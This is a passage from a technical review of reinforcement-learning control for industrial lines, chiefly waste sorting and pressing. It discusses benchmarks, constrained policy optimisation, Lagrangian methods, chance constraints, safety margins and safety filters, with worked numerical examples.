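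The container studies compare learned controllers with rules, so they don't show how far either is from the best possible result. Müller, Wenzel and Windisch designed *LineFlow* to measure that distance. It simulates factories that make separate parts, with stations linked by buffers of limited size. A full buffer blocks the station before it, and the blockage can spread back through the line. The score adds the value of finished parts and subtracts the cost of scrap.

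In one task, the first station makes glued parts that expire if they wait too long in the buffer. If it works too fast, parts expire, and if it works too slowly, the assembly station stands idle. On average, assembly takes 22 time units plus 2 for collecting parts, and making a part takes 5.5, so the ideal pause for the first station is 18.5. In a harder version, the assembly time jumps without warning. Other tasks divide workers among stations or parts among parallel machines.

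The table gives the mean score of the best algorithm on each task, after tuning.

| Task | Optimum | Best learned controller | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | 156.2 | 157.7 (PPO with memory) | 101% |
| Pause that must change | 114.8 | 105.9 (PPO with memory) | 92% |
| Workers, 3 stations | 287.1 | 278.9 (A2C) | 97% |
| Workers, 5 stations | 236.3 | 211.9 (PPO with memory) | 90% |
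| Parts, 3 machines | 582.7 | 578.7 (PPO) | 99% |
| Parts, 5 machines | 738.3 | 664 (TRPO) | 90% |

Scores can slightly exceed the optimum because the optimum is an average over random runs. No algorithm was best in every setting. A2C did well on the task with workers but reached only about half the optimum when distributing parts among three machines. Scores fell by seven to nine percentage points when the number of stations or machines rose from three to five, even though the optimal rule for distributing parts is very simple, which is to send each part to the emptiest buffer and collect from the fullest.

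The largest test combined all of these decisions on one line. Early in training, scrap far outweighed finished parts, so the reward was strongly negative. The controllers then learned to avoid scrap by jamming the line, which gave a reward of exactly zero. In one case, PPO sent every component to the first assembly station and none to the second, so the buffer between them filled up and production stopped. None of the algorithms escaped this state when trained from scratch, because a jammed line produces no new experience to learn from.

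A purity penalty could have the same effect. If it outweighs the throughput reward an untrained controller can get, the controller may learn to feed almost no material, which meets the purity limit but makes no money.

Müller and colleagues solved the jamming problem with a curriculum that began with a low penalty for scrap and raised it each time the controller scored above 100 in five consecutive evaluations. PPO with memory then earned a large positive reward, though it took almost six days to train. It still scored below a hand-written rule, which reached 254.6. That rule gave priority to the emptiest buffers and the later stations. It used a fixed pause and a fixed number of workers at each station, which the researchers found by trying many combinations. Rules that moved workers as the buffers changed did worse because the workers spent too much time walking between stations. Rules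 also outperformed learned controllers in the combined sorting-and-pressing benchmark by Maus and colleagues.

### Fitting simulations to plant data

ContainerGym's advantage over the simulated sorters is that its fill rates and press times come from a plant, whereas researchers assumed the sorters' accuracy curves. The simulated press should therefore be about as busy as the real one. The 2024 study also had a realistic baseline from the plant, a rule close to the one its staff already used. An engineer can also use ContainerGym to test a layout with 12 containers and one press before building it.

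ContainerGym's averages are fitted, but it draws the random part of the filling separately for each container. In a real plant, several containers fill faster at once when a wheel loader drops a large batch into the feed. They are then more likely to need the press at the same time, so the simulation probably understates collisions. Replaying recorded volumes from all the containers would show by how much.

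The way sensor noise is modelled may cause an error in the other direction. The 2024 study describes ε as measurement noise, but its formula adds ε to the material in the container. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise is typically ten times as large as the noise from one step. A real sensor's errors would not accumulate this way, so the simulated volumes may vary too much. But the simulated controller receives the exact volume at every step, which no real controller can.

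*LineFlow* checks its simulator against public data from a Bosch production line. Müller and colleagues reconstructed part of the line, and the simulated number of finished parts closely matched the real one. This match is reassuring about average speed but provides little evidence about jams. They also report that processing times closely follow the exponential distribution that the simulator assumes. Because the timestamps were coarse, they tested averages over 100 consecutive parts. If individual times were independent and exponential, these averages would form a narrow bell curve. Averages that still look exponential suggest long stoppages or slow drifts, the conditions under which buffers fill up.

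The container controllers have not yet had a comparable check. Pendyala's (2026) dissertation, *Optimizing Industrial Processes through Reinforcement Learning*, brings together the three container studies, and its abstract describes simulated experiments but no trial in the plant.

Adding purity would also change when a container should be emptied. A container below its purity limit needs more clean material before pressing, but the collision model might force it to empty at the lower ideal volume, when little of that material has been added. This would free the press on time but produce an off-specification bale.

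## Training methods that treat the purity limit as a constraint

In the simulated sorting lines, the purity limit was one term of the reward, so a controller could make up for a breach by feeding more material. Constrained training takes the limit out of the reward and maximises throughput only among policies that keep violations within a budget. The plant owner sets the budget, and the algorithm adjusts how heavily it weighs violations to meet it.

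### Reward, cost and budget

Researchers usually write this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and random transitions, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, which the simulator returns at each step alongside the reward. On a sorting line, the reward rₜ could be the amount fed in step t, and the cost cₜ could be 1 when a container is below its purity limit and 0 otherwise. Training then searches for the policy π that solves

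maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, γ is the discount factor and d is the limit on violations.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition that allows several costs, each with its own budget, so a line with five containers can have five constraints. Separate constraints fix the weakness of the averaged reward that Maus and colleagues gave their sorting controller. With that reward, four clean containers could offset a fifth that was ten points below its limit.

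What the controller learns depends on how the cost is defined. If the simulator assigns a cost of 1 to every step with purity below the limit, the controller has to keep even half-filled containers within the limit. If it assigns that cost only when an off-specification container goes to the press, purity can dip and recover while the container fills, which a limit on finished bales allows. Discounting also reduces the weight of later breaches. With γ = 0.99, a breach 100 steps away counts for only 37% of a breach now, although the buyer rejects the bale either way.

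### Three ways to write the limit

Let Pₜ be the purity of a container at step t and θ its purity limit. The table gives three versions of the requirement, without discounting.

| Form | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | E[number of steps with Pₜ < θ] ≤ d | Runs have at most d violating steps on average |
| Chance | Pr(Pₜ ≥ θ at every step) ≥ 1 − α | At least a share 1 − α of runs have no violation |
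| Hard | Pₜ ≥ θ at every step of every run | No run has a violation |

Suppose the budget is five violating steps per 100-step run, and two controllers each complete 20 runs. Controller A breaks the purity limit for five steps in every run. Controller B has 19 clean runs and one in which the container is below the purity limit for all 100 steps. Both average five violations per run, so both meet the limit on expected violations, but B produced a container of unsaleable plastic. A chance constraint with α = 1% would reject both controllers. With α = 5% it would accept B, because the constraint depends only on how many runs fail, not on how badly they fail.

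A limit in expectation is weaker still if it applies to average purity. For example, nineteen bales at 95% and one at 75% average 94%. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, object that limits in expectation allow violations, very loosely speaking, half of the time. This is a fair criticism of a limit on average purity, since about half the bales will fall below the average, but it applies less well to a budget on the number of violations, which the owner can make as small as necessary.

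A small enough budget also implies a chance constraint. The share of runs with a violation cannot exceed the average number of violating steps per run, so d = 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of runs have no violations. But if a breach typically lasts 20 steps, that budget permits only one failed run in 2,000, and an owner who would have accepted one in 100 loses throughput unnecessarily. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, derive bounds showing that constraining the probability of a violation offers a better trade-off between performance and safety than limiting cumulative cost.

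A chance constraint must also specify the period it covers. If each step has a 99% chance of meeting the limit and the steps are independent, only 37% of 100-step runs have no violations. Container purity changes slowly, so violations would cluster and more runs would have none, but the share would still be well below 99%.

Bloor and colleagues classify safety requirements by how strictly constraints must hold and when. Statistical safety requires constraints to hold in expectation, while hard safety requires them to hold at every time step. Either kind may apply during training, when the controller explores, or during deployment, when its policy is finished. They judge that process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas standard constrained methods mainly provide statistical safety for the finished policy.

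Their judgement covers product quality as well as temperature limits, but it is stricter than most purity limits require. For a contract that covers only finished bales, a chance constraint on those bales fits better. Training normally takes place in a simulator.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a constrained problem is to combine reward and cost using a weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

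L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

Training changes the policy to increase L and changes λ to decrease it. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and estimate its expected cost J_c.
2. Update the weight: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η sets the size of the change.
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, using r − λ·c as the reward.

λ rises when violations exceed the budget, making the next policy more cautious, and falls when they are below it, allowing the controller to feed more material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

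A fixed penalty also weighs violations against reward, but the engineer has to guess the weight. In one of the simulated robot tasks that Achiam and colleagues tried, a penalty weight of 1 produced policies that collected reward but violated the constraint heavily, while a weight of 5 produced policies that avoided violations but never learned to earn reward. With a learned weight, the engineer instead specifies the allowed number of violations, which a plant can take from its contracts or its record of rejected loads.

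The final value of λ estimates how much extra reward the line would earn if the owner allowed one more violation. The owner can compare this with the buyer's deduction for a bad bale.

However, λ adapts only during training. The installed policy is an ordinary neural network with no multiplier. If the real sorter makes more mistakes than the simulated one, violations will exceed the budget and nothing will increase the penalty for them.

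### Why the weight oscillates

In this invented example, the budget is two violating steps per run and η is 0.1. If λ stayed fixed, the policy would eventually settle at 12 − 10λ violating steps per run, or at zero if that is negative. The correct weight is therefore λ = 1, which meets the budget exactly. Each round of training moves the policy halfway from its current number of violating steps to the number it would settle at under the current λ.

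| Round | λ | Violating steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.36 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 2.2 |

The weight λ reaches its correct value after one round, but the policy has not yet adjusted to it and still violates the limit in seven steps. Violations above the budget keep raising λ, which reaches 1.65. By round 6 the controller is far too conservative and loses throughput for no benefit. Then λ falls too far, and in round 10 violations exceed the budget again, so stopping training there would produce a controller that breaks the limit too often.

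Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this by comparing the update to a PID controller. The standard rule adds up past errors, so it has only an integral term. They add the proportional and derivative terms. In the example, the proportional term would have shrunk with the excess as violations fell from seven, so λ could have started to fall sooner. Their version set a new best result on Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks.

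Oscillation remains a problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and shows that the earlier rules are special cases of it. Its evidence comes only from simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, and finds that it gets worse when a neural network assigns a different multiplier to each state.

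Purity limits on several products need several multipliers. Petsagkourakis and colleagues warn that adaptive multipliers are hard to justify in theory for such limits, and that they tend to cause numerical problems when there are many constraints and different ones matter at different times. A five-container line meets these conditions, because a change in the incoming waste can change which product's limit is hardest to meet.

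The Lagrangian method does not reliably enforce a hard limit, even with the budget d set to zero. Expected cost cannot be negative, so at d = 0 the weight can rise but never fall, and one unlucky round early in training makes the controller permanently more cautious. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, report that existing methods without a process model often either fail to reach near-zero violations under hard limits or become overly conservative. Their method reserves part of every policy update for reducing cost and uses the rest to raise reward.

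If no policy can meet the budget, λ keeps growing and training favours feeding as little as possible. This could easily happen in the feed-rate task of Maus and colleagues, where even a constant 10% feed broke a purity limit in at least one run. An engineer should therefore check the violation rate at a very light load before choosing a budget.

Achiam and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods provably converge to policies that satisfy the constraints, but that this guarantee covers only the policy at convergence. Training runs are finite, and the table shows how a policy can leave the permitted region after entering it.

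### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (Achiam et al., 2017) was the first general method to guarantee that neural-network policies nearly satisfy the constraints after every update. It recalculates the weight on the constraints from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the previous weight.

Before each update, the algorithm uses recent runs to estimate how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change that raises reward the most while keeping the estimated cost within the budget. It also limits how far the new policy can move from the old one, because the estimates are reliable only for policies close to the old one. If no policy within that limit meets the budget, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and reduces cost as quickly as it can.

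The proof bounds the expected cost after an update:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the maximum average difference between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's next action changes expected future cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400·ε. If each violating step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. An overload that leaves a container below its limit for many steps could easily have a larger effect than that.

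The proof also assumes that the update problem has a solution and that the algorithm solves it exactly using true averages. The practical version uses samples and linear approximations, so Achiam and colleagues add a margin by increasing the cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. On a sorting line, this would be the probability that a container drops below its purity limit during the next few batches.

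The tests used simulated robots, such as a four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In the simplest tasks, the method kept the constrained quantity almost exactly at its limit by the end of training. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit too, but overshot it during training. In the ant task, its violations spiked after about 350 updates, when the ant learned to run and the correct weight rose faster than λ did. The same problem could occur if a sorting controller suddenly discovered a profitable way to run at high load.

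The main advantage of constrained policy optimisation is that it controls violations of the purity limit during training. This matters much more on a physical line than in a simulator, where a spike in violations does no damage.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) changes how the algorithm measures the distance between policies, so that every policy an update can reach satisfies the constraint. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, ICLR 2026) moves towards the permitted region in smaller steps. It first calculates improved action probabilities without the restrictions of a neural network, guaranteeing that they are closer to the permitted region, and then trains a network to copy them.

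Mattick and colleagues prove that this class of methods converges to the safe set. They report results as good as or better than those of highly tuned constrained methods, with more stability early in training, before the policy has learned where the limits are. A network may copy the solution imperfectly, as with the planner's demonstrations in the feed-rate task, and this matters most when the solution is right at the purity limit.

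### Safety margins for batch processes

Chemical engineers often handle chance constraints differently, by training the controller to meet a stricter limit than the real one. This is called constraint tightening. They make the margin between the two limits, called a backoff, just large enough to absorb random variation.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues choose the margin as follows:

1. They train a policy with no margin.
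2. They simulate many batches and measure how widely the constrained quantity varies at each step. The initial margin is the distance between its average and a chosen extreme, such as its worst 1%.
3. They scale the margins up or down, retrain the policy and measure how many new simulated batches satisfy every constraint.
4. A statistical search picks the next scale to try, until the proportion of successful batches is just high enough.

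For a sorting container, the margin above the purity limit should shrink as material accumulates. Suppose the purity of single batches varies independently with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The standard deviation of the average is then 1.5 points after four batches and 0.5 after 36. To keep 99% of containers above the limit at a given moment, the controller must aim about 3.5 points above it after four batches but only 1.2 points after 36. If the limit applies only to the finished bale, the smaller margin is enough. On the Leoben chip sorter, each point of purity required lowering occupation density by four to five points, so the larger margin would substantially reduce throughput.

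The researchers tested the method on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make phycocyanin, a blue food colouring. The controller set the light intensity and nitrate supply, and had to keep nitrate below one limit and the ratio of product to biomass below another throughout the batch. In one test, the equations were known but some of their parameters were uncertain. In the other, the controller trained on a statistical model fitted to only eight batches.

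| Case | Required share of compliant batches | Without margin | With margin | Change in final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | −2.4% |
| Model fitted to data | 95% | 24% | 97% | −10.5% |

Without a margin, 49% of the 1,000 test batches broke a limit in the first case and 76% in the second. The margins solved this but moderately reduced the amount of product.

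The mathematical guarantee comes from testing the trained policy. A standard formula uses the number of failures in a set of independent simulated batches to give a lower bound on the true success rate at a chosen confidence level. With no failures, it takes 459 batches to show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of batches will comply. Even if all 20 test runs in the feed-rate study had been clean, they could have shown only a success rate of at least about 79% at the same confidence level. The test works for any controller, regardless of how it was trained.

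The proof requires independent runs that represent the real process. If the simulator overstates purity by three points, the plant could still fail regularly after a perfect result on 1,000 simulated batches. The stated confidence also applies only to a single test of a finished policy, but the search tests a new policy after every change in the margin, up to 13 times in these examples, so one is more likely to pass by luck. A final test on new runs would remove this problem.

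When several limits must hold together, *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) splits the joint requirement into one requirement per constraint, then sets a margin for each. In general, one can divide the total allowed failure rate among the constraints. With five products and a total of 1%, each product would get 0.2%. This is safe but cautious, because one surge of dirty waste can spoil several products at once, and when failures overlap, fewer than 1% of runs fail.

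Another approach restricts what the controller can learn. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) start from the written operating recipe for a chemical process with strict quality and safety limits, and use reinforcement learning to adjust only the parameters of the recipe and its simple controllers. They report that this needs much less data and handles constraints better than standard reinforcement learning. Operators can also read the adjusted recipe, which makes it easier to see why the controller slows down before a limit.

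### Results on industrial planning problems

Most comparisons of constrained methods use simulated robots. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine tasks from industrial planning and control, including blending raw materials to meet quality limits. They trained five algorithms and compared them with the best solution a conventional optimisation program could find while satisfying every constraint.

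The table shows results for seven of the tasks and the four better algorithms. CPO is constrained policy optimisation. OnCRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing cost. TRPO-Lagrangian uses a learned weight on the cost, and P3O adds a penalty to PPO. Each cell gives the reward, then the violation cost, whose units differ between tasks.

| Task | Optimum | CPO | OnCRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
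|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 11,266 | 7,303 / 0 | 7,599 / 0 | 7,198 / 0 | 1,499 / 0 |
| Power grid expansion | −268 | −313 / 0 | −298 / 0 | −352 / 0 | −346 / 79 |
| Generator scheduling | −197,258 | −236,553 / 5.6 | −236,989 / 8.6 | −218,334 / 9.2 | −556,101 / 0 |
| Compressor maintenance | −1,222 | −1,284 / 30 | −1,277 / 26 | −1,273 / 20 | −1,188 / 752 |
| Battery storage | −54,173 | −95,198 / 0.02 | −90,590 / 0.02 | −90,266 / 0.02 | −111,255 / 0.02 |
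| Blending | 1,800 | 0 / 190 | 0.03 / 200 | 0.03 / 190 | 0.04 / 270 |
| Batch production | 364 | −31 / 71 | −33 / 71 | −12 / 71 | −32 / 71 |

CPO, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within every limit in the inventory and grid expansion tasks, and nearly did so in battery storage, but their financial results were often poor. The best inventory controller earned two thirds of the optimum, and the best battery controller spent 67% more than necessary. In generator scheduling, P3O was the only one of the four methods with no violations, but its operating cost was 2.8 times the optimum.

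In the maintenance task, P3O scored better than the optimum only because it broke the constraints. The fifth algorithm, DDPG-Lagrangian, did the same to an extreme degree in grid expansion, with a reward of −19 and a violation cost of 689,140.

Every algorithm failed at blending, the task closest to purity control. The controllers earned almost nothing and still broke limits, although the optimisation program found a compliant plan that could earn 1,800. The test case was small, with two raw materials, two products, two quality properties, four blending tanks and six time periods. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the algorithms failed because the set of permitted actions has an irregular shape, which makes steady improvement difficult. The violation measure also covers tank capacities and a ban on filling and emptying a tank at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the failure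 concerned product quality.

A sorting line is simpler in some respects, since a controller that sets only the feed rate makes one decision. But the benchmark tasks were deterministic, so the controllers did not face unexpected material. The optimisation program also used the complete problem description, an advantage like that of the planner with foresight in the feed-rate task.

### Are limits on averages enough for a plant?

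Supporters of constrained training argue that people can specify limits more easily than penalties for violating them. According to *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), earlier work found that describing a task through constraints is often more natural, especially as tasks become more complex. A plant manager can say how many rejected loads per year are acceptable, but would struggle to say how much reward to deduct for a step at 93.9% purity.

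Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, argue against guarantees based on expected cost, which they say describes safety only in aggregate and does not directly indicate whether the current action is leading towards a violation. They add that the learning signal becomes sparse as violations become rare.

Strict purity limits make training difficult because failures are rare. Suppose one bale in 1,000 may fail and each round of training simulates 100 bales. A policy that exactly meets this limit will have no failed bales in 90% of rounds. The multiplier then falls slightly in most rounds and jumps when a bale fails, by at least nine times the usual fall. Simulating more bales per round would smooth out these changes but slow training. Using the size of the purity reserve as an early warning would give the controller information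 in every round.

Hao and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a learned risk score that extends the warning to earlier states. In its simplest form, the score is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a container 10 steps from a violation scores 0.90 and one 100 steps away scores 0.37. The score can therefore flag a nearly full container that still meets its purity limit but will soon drop below it. In an emergency-braking simulation, their controller stayed safe from every starting state tested and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average. Their proof that a score of zero means lasting safety assumes a deterministic process, so it does not apply to a stream of household waste.

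Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, object that expected and chance constraints still let a controller visit unsafe states while it learns. They instead train the controller on behaviour from an existing controller or from records that contain no unsafe states. This would suit a plant with long records of in-specification operation, but the method assumes that the example behaviour is safe. They acknowledge that a small chance of leaving the safe region remains in practice.

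The right purity constraint depends mostly on how the buyer responds to a bad bale. If the buyer deducts an amount proportional to the contamination, a limit on expected total contamination matches the plant's losses well. If the buyer rejects whole loads, the plant needs a limit on the probability that a load fails. A specification such as the German one for PET bottles needs separate constraints for overall purity and for PVC.

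## Filters that overrule a learned controller

A safety filter checks each action a learned controller proposes during operation, whereas constrained training shapes the policy before installation. The filter uses a model of the process to predict the action's result. If the predicted result is within the limits, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it changes the action as little as possible or hands over to a backup controller. Researchers often call a filter a shield, especially if it replaces actions outright.

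According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), early work required shields to always be correct about what is safe and to interfere as little as possible. These requirements conflict when the model is uncertain, because a shield that must never allow an unsafe action has to block some harmless ones.

The learned controller does not have to be proven safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) makes no assumptions about the controller, so engineers can retrain it without verifying the filter again. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most approaches to safe reinforcement learning do not guarantee safety, and they survey the methods that do.

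### The smallest change that leaves a way out

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, express the filter as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, if the learned controller proposes action a_L, the filter looks for a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, up to N steps ahead, that will

minimise (a₀ − a_L)²

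subject to

- sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ), where s₀ is the present state and f is the model
- every state and action staying within its limits
- the last state, s_N, lying in a set where a known controller can stay safe indefinitely.

The filter carries out only a₀ and keeps the other actions as a backup plan. At the next step, it can always follow the rest of that plan and then switch to the known controller, so the problem still has a solution. Without the condition on s_N, the filter could approve an action that looks safe for N steps but makes a violation unavoidable soon afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) calls this passing a "point of no return".

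Model predictive shielding is simpler. It simulates taking the learned controller's proposed action for one step and then switching to a backup controller. If the simulation reaches a known safe state without breaking a limit, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

The choice between a minimal-change filter and a shield with a backup controller affects throughput. Take an illustrative sorter whose product purity is 0.98 − 0.20x at occupation density x, with a purity limit of 0.92. The learned controller proposes a density of 0.45, which would give 89% purity. A minimal-change filter lowers the density to 0.30, where purity is exactly 92%. A shield whose backup controller always runs at 0.10 would allow only a third of that density. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues criticise ordinary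 shielding because its backup policies are conservative and ignore the task, so they often hold up progress. Their version uses a planner to find a recovery that also earns reward.

### A backup plan for a container

If the purity limit applies to the finished bale, the filter can draw on the container's purity reserve. Suppose the container holds 1,000 kg at 93% purity, which gives a reserve of 10 kg, and each batch adds 200 kg of product. The controller proposes a density of 0.45 for two batches in a row. The first batch, at 89% purity, uses 6 kg of the reserve, and the filter passes it. The second would also use 6 kg, but only 4 kg are left, so the filter lowers the density to 0.40, which gives 90% purity and uses up the remaining 4 kg. From then on, the filter allows a density of at most 0.30.

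This works only if a density of 0.30 keeps the product at 92%. If the next truckload may be too dirty to reach 92% at any density, the only reliable backup is to stop the feed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) similarly stops a simulated car as its backup, because a stationary car is in a known safe state.

A sorting line takes longer to become safe, because material already on the belt still reaches the sorter after the feed stops. If that material could add 30 kg of product at 85% purity, the filter has to hold back 2.1 kg of the reserve for it. While the feed is stopped, waste keeps arriving and builds up at the plant. Stopping also cannot raise the purity of a container that is already below its limit, and the filter's problem may then have no solution.

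When a filter's optimisation can fail to find a solution, engineers usually soften the limits, letting the filter break them at a high penalty. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) did this for a filter on a real drone, because the optimisation needed a solution at every step. Softening the limits improved the simulated results and allowed the real flights to succeed, but a softened limit is no longer strictly guaranteed to hold.

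A filter that makes the smallest change now may also have to make larger ones later. In the container example, the filter let the first overload through unchanged and then had to cut every later one. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections to the filter. In a collision-avoidance problem with 100 test cases, this reduced average intervention effort by about 50% compared with a filter that accounts for only the current step. The filter keeps its original safety conditions, so a bad estimate can make it less efficient but not less safe, provided its other assumptions hold.

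### What model error costs in throughput

So far the filter has treated the purity curve as exact. If true purity may be up to e below the prediction, the filter has to require

0.98 − 0.20x − e ≥ 0.92

x ≤ 0.30 − 5e

With a possible error of 0.02, the highest permitted density falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The guarantee therefore reduces the permitted load by a third, even on days when the curve is exactly right and the product is 94% pure.

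| Possible error in purity | Highest density allowed | Load given up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0% |
| 0.5 points | 0.275 | 8% |
| 1 point | 0.25 | 17% |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 33% |
| 3 points | 0.15 | 50% |
| 5 points | 0.05 | 83% |

The separate models for the three sorters in the Leoben comparison had typical errors of 3 to 5 points. Individual errors are often larger, so a strict filter built on such a model might not let this sorter run at all.

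Better measurement reduces the margin. Suppose the plant checks the curve by counting objects in the product with an accurate camera, and sets the margin at two standard errors. Near 94% purity, counting about 560 objects gives a margin of two points. Counting four times as many, about 2,260, halves the margin and raises the permitted density from 0.20 to 0.25. Another fourfold increase, to about 9,000, raises it only to 0.275. Purity will still be more than two standard errors low about 2% of the time, so this is a chance constraint, not a hard one.

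A sensor on the incoming feed can also help by letting the filter allow a higher load when the feed is clean. Suppose the curve starts at 0.99 for clean feed and 0.97 for dirty feed. Without a reliable reading, the filter must always limit the load to 0.25, the limit for dirty feed. With one, it can allow 0.35 when the feed is clean. If each type of feed arrives half the time, the average load rises by 20%.

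Averaging within a container helps only with errors that vary from batch to batch. If the curve is too optimistic throughout, every batch adds to the shortfall.

A fixed margin must always be wide enough for the worst conditions. TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering* describes a method by Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia, published in March 2026, that adjusts the margin during operation. The method simulates each proposed action and replaces it if the simulation predicts a future violation. An adaptive safety parameter makes this check stricter when the process is more uncertain. On the sorter above, the cap could range from 0.20 during a surge of unfamiliar waste to 0.275 in steady operation. The university reports that the method reduces unnecessary interventions while keeping the safety guarantees.

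The backup in Gerold and Lucia's method is an approximate version of robust MPC, which plans for a range of possible model errors instead of one predicted outcome. The approximation makes it fast enough for real-time use. But someone has to design the robust MPC first, so a plant using this kind of filter still has to build a process model.

Some filters instead limit the probability of a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, divide the allowed risk among the steps of a run. If a 100-step run may fail with 1% probability, each step gets a budget of 0.01%. The filter passes an action only if the backup policy could follow it and still keep the risk of eventual failure under that step's budget. The strength of the guarantee depends on what is known about the process:

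- With exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- With a model estimated from data, it is a statistical guarantee.
- Without a model, the method only converges towards the right estimate of risk as it learns.

These proofs cover processes with a finite number of states. A version for larger problems uses neural networks and is safe only if its learned model is well calibrated.

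### Checking actions in advance

Schäfer and colleagues argue that checking safety online is often too slow for fast control loops, so they do most of the filter's calculation before the plant starts. They use MPC to work out every combination of state and action from which the system can stay within its limits. During operation, the filter only has to replace an unsafe action with the nearest one in this set.

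Schäfer and colleagues tested the filter on laboratory hardware, a nonlinear machine with one degree of freedom. They report that exploration stayed safe during training and that the policy converged to stable behaviour. However, such a machine has a small set of states, and its mechanics are much easier to model than a stream of household waste.

Precomputing the safe set becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* puts the limit for exact dynamic programming at about six continuous state variables. A container has two variables, mass and purity, so a table with 100 values of each has 10,000 states. Five containers have ten variables, and the table would need 10²⁰ states.

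A sorting line may avoid this because each container's purity depends only on what it already holds and what falls into it. If stopping the feed is an acceptable backup, the filter can calculate a separate load cap for each of the five containers and apply the lowest.

### Impossible actions and harmful ones

Masking removes impossible actions, whereas a filter against violations removes possible actions that it predicts would break a limit. Sending a container to a busy press is impossible, and the control system can tell this from the press's current state, so masking that action requires no prediction and does not reduce throughput. Masking improved every learned controller in the combined sorting-and-pressing benchmark, but it did not enforce a purity limit. Running the sorter at a density of 0.45 is possible and may be profitable. A filter can rule it out only by predicting purity, and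 if the prediction is too pessimistic, the plant loses output.

Besides masking, *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes two ways to handle invalid actions. Resampling rejects an invalid action and redraws until one is valid. Projection moves the action to the nearest valid one, which suits a feed rate, while masking suits a choice among containers. A plant can use these techniques to prevent violations, but the guarantee then depends on the model that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. The press-collision model of Pendyala and Glasmachers is an intermediate case because it replaced some decisions based on predicted risk but gave no guarantee.

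Projection can also interfere with training. If the cap is 0.30, proposals of 0.50 and 0.90 both become 0.30 and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the one that needs less correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with such a filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm observes only its effects. The other builds the filter into the policy, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal affects the corrected action. Adding a small penalty for each correction can also restore a preference for proposals that need less correction.

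### When the plant drifts away from the model

A filter's guarantee applies only to the process its model describes. Suppose dirt and failing valves lower the true purity curve by three points, so that it starts at 95%, while the filter still allows for an error of only two points. Purity at the permitted density of 0.20 is now 91%, but the filter passes every action up to that density because it still predicts at least 92%. The number of interventions doesn't reveal the change, so an operator has to compare predicted purity with measured purity to notice it.

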